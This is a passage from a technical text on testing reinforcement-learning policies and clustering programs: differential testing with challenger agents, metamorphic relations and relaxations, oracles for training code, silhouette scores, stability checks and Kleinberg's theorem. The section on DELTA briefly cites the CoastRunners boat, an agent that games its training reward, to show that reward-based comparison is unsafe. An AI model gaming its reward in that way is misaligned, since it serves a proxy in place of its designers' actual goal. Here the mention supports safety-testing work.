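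$$O(x, \pi) = \text{fail} \quad\text{and}\quad O(x, \pi') = \text{pass for some policy } \pi'.$$

The practical way to show that a test can be passed is to run other policies on it until one passes. Betten and colleagues use a panel of up to 20 policies and score each test by the share that fails it. If the whole panel fails, they set the score to zero and discard the test.

If any policy passes a test, that proves the other policies' failures were avoidable, but a test that every policy fails may still be possible to pass. Discarding every test that the whole panel fails therefore removes tests of any weakness that all the policies share, along with the impossible tests. For a safety-critical system, the tests of shared weaknesses may be the most important ones, so it is better to set all the failed tests aside for an engineer to examine. A hand-written controller or a planning program that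 searches through possible sequences of actions may find a way to pass them.

The verdict also depends on where the test begins. If a vehicle is 10 cm from an obstacle at full speed, there may be no policy that can stop it in time. But if the tested policy drove it there, the failure was probably avoidable from a state a few seconds earlier. Testers should therefore start the test from earlier states on the trajectory before they decide that the failure was unavoidable.

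A second policy can succeed where the first failed for reasons other than a fault in the first. It may have been lucky, which the tester can check by repeating the test with different random numbers. It may also have had better information. The delivery vehicle's controller is not told how much energy remains, so a policy with an energy gauge might complete missions that this one cannot. The failure is then avoidable, but fixing it requires changing the sensors rather than more training.

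### DELTA and the challenger agent

Comparing two policies can also reveal poor performance that no safety rule covers. He and colleagues built DELTA, a form of differential testing, for this purpose. It begins with a two-hour search for starting states from which the tested agent crashes or breaks some other hard limit, and it records every trajectory along the way. It then uses these recordings to train a second agent, the challenger, by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of data without running the simulator. Finally, it runs both agents from the same starting states and flags a state when

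$$R(\text{challenger}) > R(\text{agent}) + \delta .$$

Here $R$ is the total reward in the episode and $\delta$ is the smallest difference that counts. The tester doesn't need to know the best possible total reward, because a better one from the challenger shows that the agent could have done better. In all their experiments, He and colleagues set $\delta$ to zero.

They tried three ways of training the challenger. Behavioural cloning (BC) imitates the recorded actions. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) selects the most rewarding actions among those that resemble the recorded ones. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers its estimates for actions that the data rarely contain. They applied each method to five sets of recordings for each of five simulated tasks, which produced 75 challengers. BCQ produced the most flags on every task, with an average of 2,518 per task, although the CQL challengers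 earned higher returns on some tasks. The table shows the averages for BCQ. To count distinct flags, He and colleagues divided the possible starting states into a grid and counted the cells that contained at least one flag.

| Task | Agent's mean return | Challenger's mean return | Flagged states | Grid cells with a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: balance a pole on a cart | 495.7 | 496.0 | 106 | 81 |
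| MountainCar: drive a weak car up a hill | −129.8 | −128.2 | 3,752 | 58 |
| Acrobot: swing a two-part pendulum upwards | −81.3 | −84.2 | 5,450 | 467 |
| Hopper: make a one-legged robot hop forward | 3,162 | 3,204 | 1,739 | 1,649 |
| Walker2D: make a two-legged robot walk | 3,926 | 4,004 | 1,543 | 1,508 |

These flags are not separate faults, since the 3,752 flags in MountainCar fall into 58 grid cells. He and colleagues also found only three or four patterns of behaviour when they grouped the agent's trajectories by similarity. MountainCar and Acrobot deduct one point per step, so a flag there may mean only that the challenger finished one step sooner.

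The number of flags is a poor measure of the agent's overall quality. On Acrobot, the challenger was slightly worse than the agent on average, yet this task produced the most flags. Two policies of similar quality will each beat the other from many starting states, and with $\delta = 0$ every win by the challenger counts as a flag. Testers of real systems should set $\delta$ to the smallest loss that matters in practice.

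To repair the agents, He and colleagues trained each one further on the trajectories in which the challenger had beaten it, and the mean return rose on all five tasks. Hopper's failures fell by 74% on the starting states that had previously caused them. In a fresh search, failures fell by 31%, from 154 to 106, which is the better guide to how the repaired agent would behave in new situations. They did not give a comparison agent the same amount of extra training on other trajectories, so some of the gain may come from the additional training alone.

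### Does an unbeaten agent have to be good?

He and colleagues also claim that if the challenger fails to beat the agent, this confirms that the agent is near-optimal. Their experiments never tested this claim, because the challenger beat every agent many times. There are also good reasons to doubt it.

Differential testing works only when the two systems fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption for ordinary software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had 27 programs written separately to one specification and ran them on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than independent faults would produce. The programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

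DELTA's challenger is much less independent than those programs because it learns only from the tested agent's own experience. DELTA also assumes that the agent is deterministic, so the agent always takes the same action in a given state, and the recordings never show what another action would have done there. The challenger can use actions from similar states or combine the best parts of several trajectories. But if a delivery vehicle always passed obstacles on the right, its recordings would give a challenger little evidence that the left was shorter.

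He and colleagues warn that a challenger may miss faults in regions that the safety tests barely explored, and they recommend using DELTA only after thorough safety testing. Such testing helps vary the starting states but does much less to vary the actions, which still come from the one agent.

In the paper's repair experiment on Walker2D, the repaired agent reached a mean return of 4,399, about 10% above the challenger's 4,004. An agent that only matched the challenger from every starting state would have received no flags, even though a better policy was achievable.

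Changing $\delta$ would not justify the claim. With $\delta = 0$, an unflagged agent has done at least as well as the challenger from the states tested, and with a larger $\delta$ it may have done slightly worse. Either way, the test compares the agent only with the challenger, and how far the challenger is from the best possible policy is unknown. He et al. rightly describe their number of flags as a lower bound on the agent's shortcomings, which can be zero even for a poor agent.

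The basic rule also assumes a deterministic environment. In a random one, the challenger may win a single comparison by luck. For a version of Hopper with random gusts of wind, He and colleagues therefore ran each agent five times from every starting state and flagged the state only if a statistical test found the challenger's returns significantly higher at the 5% level. They flagged about 88 states. The change is sensible, but if the two agents were equally good from 1,000 states, such a test would still flag about 48 of them by chance. He and colleagues describe no correction for this, so some of the 88 flags may be false.

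The bigger problem for safety is that DELTA compares agents by the training reward. By that measure, the boat in CoastRunners would beat a challenger that finished the race. A challenger could also win by taking risks that the reward does not penalise. He and colleagues treat reward design as a separate problem and suggest adding other concerns to the reward. A tester could instead compare the two agents by a robustness margin, so that a flag would mean the challenger had kept further from danger.

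### Faults in the training program

A correct training program can produce a bad policy if the reward is badly chosen or the training is too short, and a faulty program can still produce a policy that works well enough. Testing the program is therefore a separate job from testing the policy. It has its own oracle problem, because nobody knows in advance what policy a correct program should produce.

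One way round this is to give the program tasks with known solutions. Zhang, Song and colleagues, in *A Test Oracle for Reinforcement Learning Software*, take theirs from control theory. They generate simple systems whose next state depends linearly on the present state $x$ and the action $u$:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t .$$

For each system they also find a controller $u_t = -K x_t$ that brings the state to zero, and a matching Lyapunov function $V(x) = x^{\top} P x$ that falls at every step while the controller is running. The reward is high when $V$ is low and the state is near zero. The training program is given the system and the reward but not the controller. If the program works, the agent it trains should learn to make $V$ fall.

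Zhang and colleagues train 20 agents on 20 such systems and start each agent from 800 random states. An agent passes if $V$ falls in the first step for a large enough share of those states, and the program passes if enough agents do. With thresholds of 95% and 75%, for example, an agent passes if $V$ falls for at least 760 of the 800 states, and the program passes if at least 15 of the 20 agents pass.

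The evaluation of this oracle used 112 versions of three well-known training programs, A2C, PPO and TD3. Half contained a deliberately inserted bug, and in three of these the bug was one that developers had made in practice. Three people with computer science degrees judged the same versions from recordings of trained agents on two standard tasks.

| Judge | Faulty versions caught, of 56 | Correct versions rejected, of 56 |
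|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov oracle, thresholds 100% and 75% | 45 | 15 |
| Lyapunov oracle, thresholds 95% and 75% | 34 | 0 |
| Human judges | 38 | 38 |

The human judges did no better than chance, so they are a weak baseline. The strictest setting caught the most bugs, but it was useless for TD3 because it rejected every version, faulty or correct. The more lenient setting raised no false alarms but missed 22 of the 56 faulty versions. Zhang and colleagues say that how best to choose the thresholds is an open problem, and a tester with a new program would have to choose them without ground truth.

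The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the 56 correct versions are copies of only three programs, mostly with irrelevant instructions added. A rejection at the lenient setting is good reason to look for a bug, but acceptance means little because about 40% of the faulty versions also passed.

A related method checks whether the agent learns as expected. In *Fuzzy Logic Guided Reward Function Variation*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) invent a policy by assigning ideal actions to selected states, and reward the agent for following it. They measure compliance with fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1. If the agent's state matches a selected state to degree 0.8 and its action matches the ideal action to degree 0.5, compliance for that step is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. Average compliance should rise during training and not collapse after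 levelling off. The oracle repeats this for many invented policies and marks the program as faulty if too few show the expected pattern.

Zhang and colleagues report that human judges did well in simple environments and the fuzzy oracle did better in complex ones. The method's weakness is its assumption about learning curves, since correct training programs can also learn unevenly or fail on a task too difficult for them. An irregular curve is therefore a reason to examine the code, but it doesn't prove there is a bug.

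Neither method tests the policy that will go into service. Even if the delivery vehicle's training program passed both, the reward might still lead the vehicle to park short of its goal. These tests are most useful after a policy has failed. In the developers' test, about 60% of missions succeeded and 8% ended in a collision, so roughly a third ran out of energy. Successful missions used only 89 of the 250 units on average, which suggests that many of the vehicles that ran out were stuck, not just slow. Before changing the reward or training for longer, the developers can check for a coding error by running the training program on tasks with known solutions.

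## Testing relations between runs when single outputs cannot be checked

Checking that a program's exponentials of 0.3 and −0.3 multiply to 1 is an example of metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998. The statement that links the outputs is a metamorphic relation. In *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing policies, a relation for a program $P$ has the form

$$\forall x, y:\quad r_i(x, y) \Rightarrow r_o(P(x), P(y)).$$

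Whenever the inputs $x$ and $y$ satisfy the condition $r_i$, the outputs must satisfy the condition $r_o$.

### The procedure

*METTLE* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) explains metamorphic testing with the sine function. A tester may not know the sine of 1.234, but can check that the program gives the same result for 1.234 and $\pi - 1.234$, because $\sin(\pi - x) = \sin x$ for every angle $x$. If a bug makes the program treat its input as degrees instead of radians, the two results will differ and reveal the error.

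1. Choose a relation, here $\sin(\pi - x) = \sin x$.
2. Run a source test. For $x = 1.234$ the program returns 0.0215.
3. Derive the follow-up test from the source test and run it. For $\pi - 1.234$, or about 1.908, the program returns 0.0333.
4. Compare the outputs. They differ by far more than rounding could explain, so the program violates the relation.
5. Decide whether the violation is a fault. The relation is a mathematical identity, so here it must be.

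The comparison needs a tolerance because computers round numbers. Seca describes a proposal by Murphy and colleagues to write a function that checks whether two outputs are close enough to count as equal. This last step, comparing the outputs, is trivial for the sine function but usually the hardest for learned components.

### Reordering six points

K-means, a widely used clustering algorithm, takes $k$ of the data points as its first cluster centres. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Most users would expect the order of the points in the file not to affect the result.

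Suppose six gearbox recordings have vibration levels of 1, 2, 6, 7, 11 and 12. A program sorts them into three clusters, using the first three recordings in the file as starting centres.

| Test | Order in the file | Starting centres | Final clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1, 6, 11, 2, 7, 12 | 1, 6, 11 | {1, 2}, {6, 7}, {11, 12} |
| Follow-up | 1, 2, 6, 7, 11, 12 | 1, 2, 6 | {1}, {2}, {6, 7, 11, 12} |

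In the follow-up test, the four largest values are nearest to the centre at 6, which moves to their average, 9. The point at 6 is now 3 away from that centre and 4 from the centre at 2, so it stays in the same cluster and the algorithm stops. The clusters differ from those of the source test, so the program violates the relation.

Xie and colleagues measure the size of a violation by the reclustering percentage,

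$$RP = \frac{d_{\text{old}} + d_{\text{new}}}{|D^T|},$$

where $d_{\text{old}}$ is the number of original points that changed cluster, $d_{\text{new}}$ is the number of added points that landed in the wrong cluster, and $|D^T|$ is the size of the changed data set. Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so the tester first has to match the clusters of the two runs. If {1} corresponds to {1, 2} and the large cluster to {6, 7}, the points at 2, 11 and 12 have moved and the percentage is 3/6, or 50%.

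If both runs start from the points at 1, 6 and 11, the violation disappears. The choice of starting centres therefore caused the violation, and the code may be a correct implementation of k-means.

### Violation rates in six clustering programs

METTLE contains eleven relations for clustering. The tester can reorder or mirror the data, shrink clusters, add points, add or remove columns, rotate or rescale the axes, or insert an outlier. The original points should keep their clusters in nearly every case. An added point should join the cluster where the tester placed it, and an outlier should not join any existing cluster.

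Xie and colleagues tested six programs from Weka, a free collection of machine learning software. X-means is a version of k-means that picks the number of clusters from a given range, and EM fits a bell-shaped distribution to each cluster. Agglomerative nesting repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, farthest-first picks centres that are far apart, and DBSCAN joins points in dense regions. They tested each relation in 100 trials, each with a new set of 50 to 200 points scattered around a few centres, usually three. A trial counted as a violation if even one point ended up in an unexpected cluster. The table gives the percentage of trials with a violation for seven of the relations. A dash means the relation did not apply.

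| Change to the data | K-means | X-means | EM | Agglomerative | Farthest-first | DBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the points | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 8 |
| Shrink clusters towards their centres | 26 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Add points near a cluster's centre | 7 | 9 | 5 | 14 | 95 | 28 |
| Add a column with each point's cluster | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Rotate the axes | 57 | 54 | 9 | 47 | 91 | 61 |
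| Rescale both axes equally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insert an outlier | 11 | 12 | 39 | 0 | 92 | 10 |

An algorithm can violate a relation often but move few points. When the testers added points near a centre, farthest-first violated the relation in 95 trials but moved only about 8% of the points on average, while X-means violated it in nine trials and moved about 36%. Averages can also hide large differences between violations. Of the five k-means violations after reordering, three moved less than 1% of the points and two moved nearly half, so none was close to the mean of 19%. In the two large violations, k-means had merged two clusters and split another, as it did with the six gearbox recordings.

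The violations after rotation are surprising because rotating the axes leaves all distances between points unchanged. Xie and colleagues found the main cause in Weka's source code. Before measuring distances, the programs rescale each column to run from 0 to 1:

$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}} .$$

If the points form a long, thin diagonal band, both columns cover the same range, so rescaling keeps the band thin. After a 45° rotation, the band lies along one axis, and rescaling stretches its short side to match its long side. This changes the distances the program uses, even though the rotation itself did not change the shape of the data.

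This step probably also explains much of the row of zeros, because it cancels any rescaling by the tester. DBSCAN used a fixed neighbourhood radius of 0.1 while the testers multiplied the coordinates by factors from 0.2 to 5, which would normally change its clusters greatly. Xie and colleagues suggest that the rescaling relation may be a necessary property of all six systems. That may be true of Weka's programs, but a correct DBSCAN implementation without the built-in step could violate it.

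### Faults and unmet expectations

Xie and colleagues distinguish two kinds of relation. A necessary property follows from the algorithm itself, so a violation means the code contains a fault. A user expectation is something the user wants from a clustering, whether or not the algorithm provides it. If a program violates an expectation, the code may be correct but the algorithm may be unsuitable for that user.

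The same relation can be a requirement for one algorithm and only an expectation for another. One such relation is that reordering the data should leave the clusters unchanged. Agglomerative nesting starts with every point as its own cluster and merges by distance alone, so order can't matter unless two distances are exactly equal. Without such ties, a violation would expose a bug. For k-means with random starting centres, the relation is only an expectation. For DBSCAN, it fails at the edges of clusters, because a point within reach of two clusters goes to whichever one the program finds first.

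A tester who mixes up the two kinds will report bugs in correct code or dismiss real ones. In a safety-critical use, an unmet expectation can matter as much as a bug. If the crane's engineers schedule maintenance by cluster, they need groups that don't depend on the order of the rows in the file, so k-means with random starts is a poor choice even if the code is correct.

To choose between programs, Xie and colleagues have users divide the relations into "must have" and "nice to have". Users reject any program that violates a must-have relation and give each remaining program the score

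$$S = \sum_{j} w_{1j}\, w_{2j}\, x_j ,$$

where $w_{1j}$ is the importance of relation $j$, $w_{2j}$ is the severity of the kind of violation seen, and $x_j$ is 1 if the program violated the relation at least once and 0 otherwise. The lowest score wins. Since $x_j$ ignores frequency, five violations in 100 trials count as much as 90, and it would be better to use the violation rate instead.

The experiment used well-separated clusters in two dimensions and fixed settings for each program. Xie and colleagues argue that other data would make little difference, but they did not test this. The crane's recordings have many more dimensions and may not form clusters, so the engineers would have to retest the relations on their own data.

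Testing an anomaly detector requires some relations under which the output changes. The engineers could add an artificial knock to a recording, once per turn of the gear, and require that the anomaly score never fall as the knock gets louder. They can check this without knowing the right threshold or having a recording of a cracked tooth, but they need to know roughly how a cracked tooth changes the vibration.

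### Making the task easier for a policy

*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) proposes testing a policy by comparing a starting state with an easier version of it. If the policy succeeds from the harder state, it should also succeed from the easier one. Suppose the delivery vehicle reaches its goal from some starting state, but runs out of energy when the tester removes the obstacle and repeats the mission with the same random numbers. That failure was avoidable, because the wheel speeds from the first run would still have brought the vehicle to the goal.

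Enişer (2025), in *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, gives the full argument. A state $t$ relaxes a state $s$ if, for every policy that starts from $s$, there is a policy that starts from $t$ and succeeds under every sequence of random events under which the first one succeeds. Let $P(\pi, s)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ fails from $s$, and let $P^{*}(s)$ be the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve. If $t$ relaxes $s$ and $\pi$ fails more often from $t$ than from $s$, then

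$$P^{*}(t) \le P^{*}(s) \le P(\pi, s) < P(\pi, t).$$

The first inequality follows from the definition of a relaxation, the second holds because no policy beats the best one, and the tester observed the third. Some policy therefore fails less often from $t$ than $\pi$ does. The tester learns this without finding that policy, whereas differential testing needs a second policy that succeeds.

The test is valid only if $t$ is a true relaxation of $s$. Removing a car meets this condition in Highway, a driving game that Enişer's team built, because the other cars never change lane or speed. On a real road, removing a slow lorry might let the car behind it accelerate into the tested vehicle's path. The random events must also match between runs. If the simulator draws random numbers for one car after another, removing a car can shift the numbers for the others, and the same random seed will then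 produce different traffic.

Enişer argues that the old decisions would also work in the two other games he used, but this is less convincing. In LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to touch down gently on its legs, the relaxation lowers the ground to give the craft more time. A craft that repeated its old engine firings would slow down near the old ground height and then drop the remaining distance. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot that repeated its old movements on smoother ground might stumble where it had stepped onto a bump. The definition requires only that some policy can still succeed, which is probably true in both cases, but the tester is relying on judgement about the task.

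### Results in three games

Enişer's tool collects varied starting states by taking random actions, then runs a trained policy from each. If the policy fails, the tool generates up to 500 slightly harder versions of the state and reports a bug if the policy succeeds from any of them when run with the same random numbers. If the policy succeeds, an extended version of the tool tries up to 500 easier states and reports every failure. The changes have to be small, because a policy that succeeds from one state will nearly always succeed from a much easier one.

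Highway is simple enough for a program to work out which failures were avoidable, so Enişer could compare the relations with a perfect oracle. Each figure is an average over eight 24-hour runs.

| Oracle in Highway | What it compares | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxation, same random numbers | Success or failure in one run each | 73.5 |
| Perfect oracle, same random numbers | All possible courses of the game | 82.0 |
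| Relaxation, failure probabilities | Failure rates over 30 runs each | 631.6 |
| Perfect oracle, failure probabilities | Policy's failure rate and the lowest possible | 650.1 |

With the same random numbers, the relaxation oracle found about 90% of the avoidable failures. The extended version reported roughly 16,000 more, but one starting state can produce hundreds of these, so they probably reflect far fewer separate weaknesses. The basic oracle found an average of about 35 bugs in LunarLander and 13 in BipedalWalker. A limited search through possible actions showed that at least half of all failures in those games were unavoidable.

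Enişer also tried a relation between actions, which flags a state if the policy succeeded from a harder version of that state but chooses a different action in this one. In Highway it identified only 38.5 true bugs. It can also flag good behaviour, since a driver may sensibly change lanes once a car has gone. Relations between actions are still useful in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025), which uses them to express domain knowledge without assuming that any particular action is correct.

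Finding these bugs helped only somewhat to fix them. When Enişer included the flagged states in training, the Highway policies had fewer bugs with no loss of reward. The LunarLander policies improved only if he accepted about 3% less reward, and the BipedalWalker policies did not improve.

### Allowing for chance

When both runs use the same random numbers, a violation shows that the failure was avoidable under those random events. But even a sensible policy can produce a violation. For example, it may choose the lane that is usually safer and crash because a car happens to enter it. Another policy would have avoided that crash, though perhaps only by taking a greater risk. Enişer uses such failures as a quick substitute for comparing failure probabilities. This worked well in LunarLander, where 99% of them also appeared as bugs when he compared failure rates.

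Those failure rates were estimates from 30 runs. Suppose a policy fails in 9 of 30 runs from the hard state and in 12 of 30 from the easy one. The difference is 10 percentage points, but its standard error is about 12 points, so it could easily be chance. With 400 runs from each state and the same percentages, the standard error falls to about 3.4 points, and the difference is unlikely to be chance.

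As with DELTA, the number of comparisons adds to the problem, because Enişer's oracle reports a bug if any of up to 500 harder states has a lower estimated failure rate. In Highway, the total of 631.6 is close to the perfect oracle's 650.1, but the two oracles may have flagged different states. Enişer leaves confidence bounds on these estimates to future work. Until then, a tester can repeat both runs in each reported pair many times with fresh random numbers before concluding that the policy has a bug.

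An example property in NOMOS, a language that Enişer and his co-workers designed for writing relations, has the same weakness. It compares ten games of LunarLander from one state with ten from an easier version of that state, and requires at least as many wins from the easier one. If a policy won 90% of games from both states, and the games were independent, it would violate this property by chance about 34% of the time. Each pair of games shares its random numbers, which should lower that figure, but ten games are still too few to judge the policy.

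### Where relations come from

According to *Metamorphic Testing with Causal Graphs*, writing relations generally takes extensive domain expertise. The paper's method generates them from a diagram of which quantities influence which others. If a diagram of the crane had an arrow to vibration from load but not from the operator's name, the tests would vary the name and check that vibration stayed the same. In controlled experiments, the method tolerated errors in the diagram. Somebody still has to draw the diagram, though engineers may find that easier than inventing relations one by one.

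Some relaxations for policies need little knowledge. Enişer points out that a program could generate them by adding fuel, postponing deadlines or widening time windows. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, went further for planning problems, in which a policy must reach a goal at the lowest cost. They define a bug as a state from which the policy does worse than necessary, and note that deciding this exactly is as hard as finding the best plan. One family of their oracles alters a state to produce a related one for comparison. The other tracks upper bounds on the lowest possible cost across the states it meets, so a policy that exceeds a bound must be doing worse than necessary.

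On policies built from ASNets, a type of neural network for planning, these oracles found bugs much faster than oracles that search for better plans. Combining the two approaches was almost always best. But the relations rely on a written model of what every action does. Planning problems come with one, but the delivery vehicle has only a simulator, so its testers would have to choose their own relaxations. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, by Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, compares policies for the same problem.

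Such relations are increasingly needed as robots take on more varied tasks. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision Language Action Enabled Robots* (2026) deals with controllers that follow written instructions using camera images. Without such relations, each instruction would need its own oracle, which would take a lot of work to create and couldn't be reused for the next instruction.

### Is a set of relations strong enough?

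*Gimitest* describes relations as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. As an extreme example, the delivery vehicle that never moves can't violate a relaxation relation, because it never succeeds from a hard state. Testers therefore also need a direct pass rule, such as a minimum share of missions that must reach the goal.

Some relations are too weak to be worth testing. Giving the delivery vehicle more energy is a valid relaxation, but its controller doesn't receive the energy level. With the same random numbers, the vehicle would drive as before and only last longer, so a success could never turn into a failure. Passing this test repeatedly would therefore provide no information about the policy.

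The most direct way to measure the strength of the relations is to plant faults in the program and count how many they catch, as in mutation testing. This is easy to do by hand for the sine function.

| Planted fault | $\sin(\pi - x) = \sin x$ | $\sin(-x) = -\sin x$ | $\sin^2 x + \sin^2(\tfrac{\pi}{2} - x) = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the input as degrees | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Returns twice the sine | Missed | Missed | Caught |
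| Returns the cosine | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Returns the sine with the wrong sign | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The middle relation detects no fault that the first one misses, so a tester short of time could drop it. None of the three detects the wrong sign, although checking a single known value, $\sin(\pi/2) = 1$, would expose it. The number of relations is therefore a poor guide to how well they detect faults. Testers would do better to look for the faults that all the relations miss and add a relation, or a known answer, for each.

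To plant faults in the delivery vehicle, the testers could swap the readings for the goal and the obstacle, freeze one sensor, or stop the training early. They should also run the relations on the unaltered policy and examine some of its violations, since a relation that flags everything will catch every planted fault. Xie and colleagues cite a study of image classifiers in which the relations caught 71% of the faults planted in the code. Such a figure applies only to the kinds of fault the testers planted, and a badly chosen reward or a gap in the training data may not resemble any of them.

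## Judging clusterings and anomaly detectors without labels

Metamorphic relations can expose inconsistent behaviour, but an engineer with two consistent clusterings or detectors still has to choose one and decide whether it is good enough. Internal indices score each candidate using only the data and the component's outputs. They are easy to compute, but they mostly measure geometry, such as how compact the clusters are, and a compact cluster may not correspond to a fault such as a cracked gear tooth.

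### The silhouette score

The best-known internal index for clusterings is the silhouette score. For one data point, let $a$ be the average distance to the other points in its cluster, and let $b$ be the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)} .$$

A point's silhouette score runs from −1 to 1. A score near 1 means the point is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, and a negative score means another cluster is closer on average. A point alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention. Most software averages the scores of all the points to grade the whole clustering.

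The score works well on the six gearbox recordings that k-means grouped in two different ways. In the grouping {1, 2}, {6, 7}, {11, 12}, the recording at 1 is a distance of 1 from the other recording in its cluster and an average of 5.5 from those in the middle cluster, so its score is (5.5 − 1)/5.5, or 0.82. The average score over the six recordings is 0.79, compared with 0.26 for the poor grouping {1}, {2}, {6, 7, 11, 12}.

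Suppose there are ten recordings. Four come from light loads, with vibration levels of 10, 11, 12 and 13, and four from heavy loads, with levels of 30, 31, 32 and 33. The last two, at 36 and 37, come from a gearbox with a cracked tooth. The table compares a clustering that keeps the cracked-tooth recordings separate with one that merges them with the heavy-load recordings.

| Average silhouette score | Cracked tooth separate | Cracked tooth merged |
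|---|---|---|
| Light loads | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Heavy loads | 0.65 | 0.84, including the cracked tooth |
| Cracked tooth | 0.80 | – |
| All ten points | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Average of the cluster averages | 0.79 | 0.88 |

An engineer who picked the clustering with the higher score would lose the cracked-tooth cluster, the only one that matters for safety. For example, when the cracked tooth has its own cluster, the recording at 33 is on average 3.5 away from the nearest other cluster and scores 0.43. After the merger, the nearest other cluster is the light loads, 21.5 away, so the recording's score rises to 0.88 even though its own cluster has become looser.

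Unequal cluster sizes can also inflate the average silhouette score. In *Revisiting Silhouette Aggregation*, Pavlopoulos, Vardakas and Likas (2024) generated four clusters of 100 points each, two of which overlapped, and obtained an average score of 0.623. They then added 5,000 points to a cluster far from the others. The average rose by 41%, although the overlapping clusters were as badly separated as before. They recommend averaging within each cluster first and then across clusters, which kept the score nearly constant in this experiment. For large data sets, where software usually computes the score on a random sample, they also recommend drawing the same number of points from each cluster, because a simple random sample may miss a small cluster.

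The last row of the table shows that averaging by cluster would not have kept the cracked tooth in a separate cluster. This averaging can also err in the opposite direction. *An upper bound on the silhouette evaluation metric for clustering* (2025) warns that it may favour a few tiny clusters of outliers and hide poor structure elsewhere. It is safer to report every cluster's score and have an engineer look at some members of each, especially when merging clusters has raised the average.

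### Stability under resampling

Another approach is to check whether the clusters reappear when the data change slightly. von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, describes the usual procedure. The tester draws $B$ random subsamples of the data, clusters each into $k$ groups, and computes the average disagreement between the results:

$$\text{Instab}(k) = \frac{1}{B^2} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \sum_{b'=1}^{B} d(C_b, C_{b'}) .$$

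The distance $d$ is the share of points that two clusterings put in different clusters, after the tester has matched the cluster numbers as well as possible. Testers often repeat the comparison for several values of $k$ and choose the value that gives the most stable clusterings. Instability tends to grow with $k$ even in data with no clusters, so before choosing, they should compare it with the instability on structureless data of the same size.

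A stable clustering can still be wrong. With $k = 2$, k-means will separate light loads from everything else in almost any large subsample of recordings like the ten above, so it will merge the cracked tooth with the heavy loads and the instability will be close to zero. Von Luxburg gives the general result for an ideal k-means that always finds the clustering with the smallest total squared distance from points to their cluster centres. If only one clustering achieves that minimum, the instability falls to zero as the samples grow, whether or not $k$ is correct. Instability persists only when several clusterings tie, for instance when k-means has to divide three equally spaced clusters into two groups.

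The result is less of a problem for the samples and programs people use in practice. When $k$ is too large, a boundary has to cut through a dense group of points, and it shifts from sample to sample. Ordinary k-means also depends on its starting centres, so if the data form two well-separated groups and $k = 3$, about half the runs may split one group and half the other. Checking stability therefore detects too many clusters reasonably well but often misses too few. Too few is the more serious error for a safety engineer, because it puts the cracked tooth in the same cluster as the heavy loads.

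The size of the hazardous group also affects the stability check. If four recordings in 1,000 come from a cracked tooth, a random half of the data contains none of them about 6% of the time. Even if the program puts all four in a different cluster on each run, the distance between two clusterings changes by only 0.4 percentage points. Von Luxburg is surely right that nobody should use a completely unstable clustering, so the check is worth running to reject candidates, but it gives little reason to accept one.

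### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

It is natural to hope for a clustering method that works properly on any data, so that nobody has to judge the results. Jon Kleinberg showed in 2002 that three reasonable-looking conditions on such a method contradict each other. The method receives the distances between a finite set of points and returns a single division into clusters. The conditions are:

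- Scale invariance: multiplying all the distances by the same positive number leaves the clusters unchanged.
- Richness: every possible division of the points is the output for some set of distances.
- Consistency: the clusters stay the same if points in the same cluster move closer together and points in different clusters move further apart.

No method satisfies all three. Suppose a method $f$ did. By richness, there are distances $d$ for which $f$ puts all the points in one cluster, and distances $d'$ for which it puts every point in its own cluster. Multiply $d'$ by a positive number $\beta$ so small that every distance in $\beta d'$ is below the matching distance in $d$. By scale invariance, $f(\beta d')$ still puts every point in its own cluster. But going from $d$ to $\beta d'$ only moves points in the same cluster closer together, so by consistency $f(\beta d')$ must put them all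 in one cluster. This is a contradiction if there are two or more points.

*How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy* (2022) notes that any two of the conditions are compatible. The table gives a simple rule for each pair and the condition that the rule breaks.

| Rule | Broken condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Merge the two closest clusters until $k$ remain | Richness | The output always has $k$ clusters |
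| Join points that are less than a fixed distance apart | Scale invariance | Doubling every distance can split clusters |
| Join points that are less than a fixed fraction of the largest distance apart | Consistency | Moving one cluster away raises the limit, so other clusters may merge |

The theorem rules out a universal method with all three properties. It does not show that all clusterings are equally good for a given job. The crane's engineers always measure vibration in the same units, so they lose little by giving up scale invariance. The theorem applies to methods that produce clusters, not to scores such as the silhouette.

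Consistency is the most disputed condition. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) points out that moving the points of a cluster closer together can create two tight groups inside it, and a method that obeys consistency has to ignore these groups. The paper shows that the conflict disappears if the method may return a hierarchy, in which clusters contain smaller clusters. It proves that infinitely many methods satisfy hierarchical versions of all three conditions, including a version of single linkage, which merges the two clusters with the closest pair of points.

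A hierarchy suits the gearbox well because it can contain a cluster of heavy loads and, within that cluster, a smaller one of cracked teeth. But the engineers still have to decide which level to act on, and that depends on what the clustering is for.

### Why unlabelled data cannot fix the miss rate

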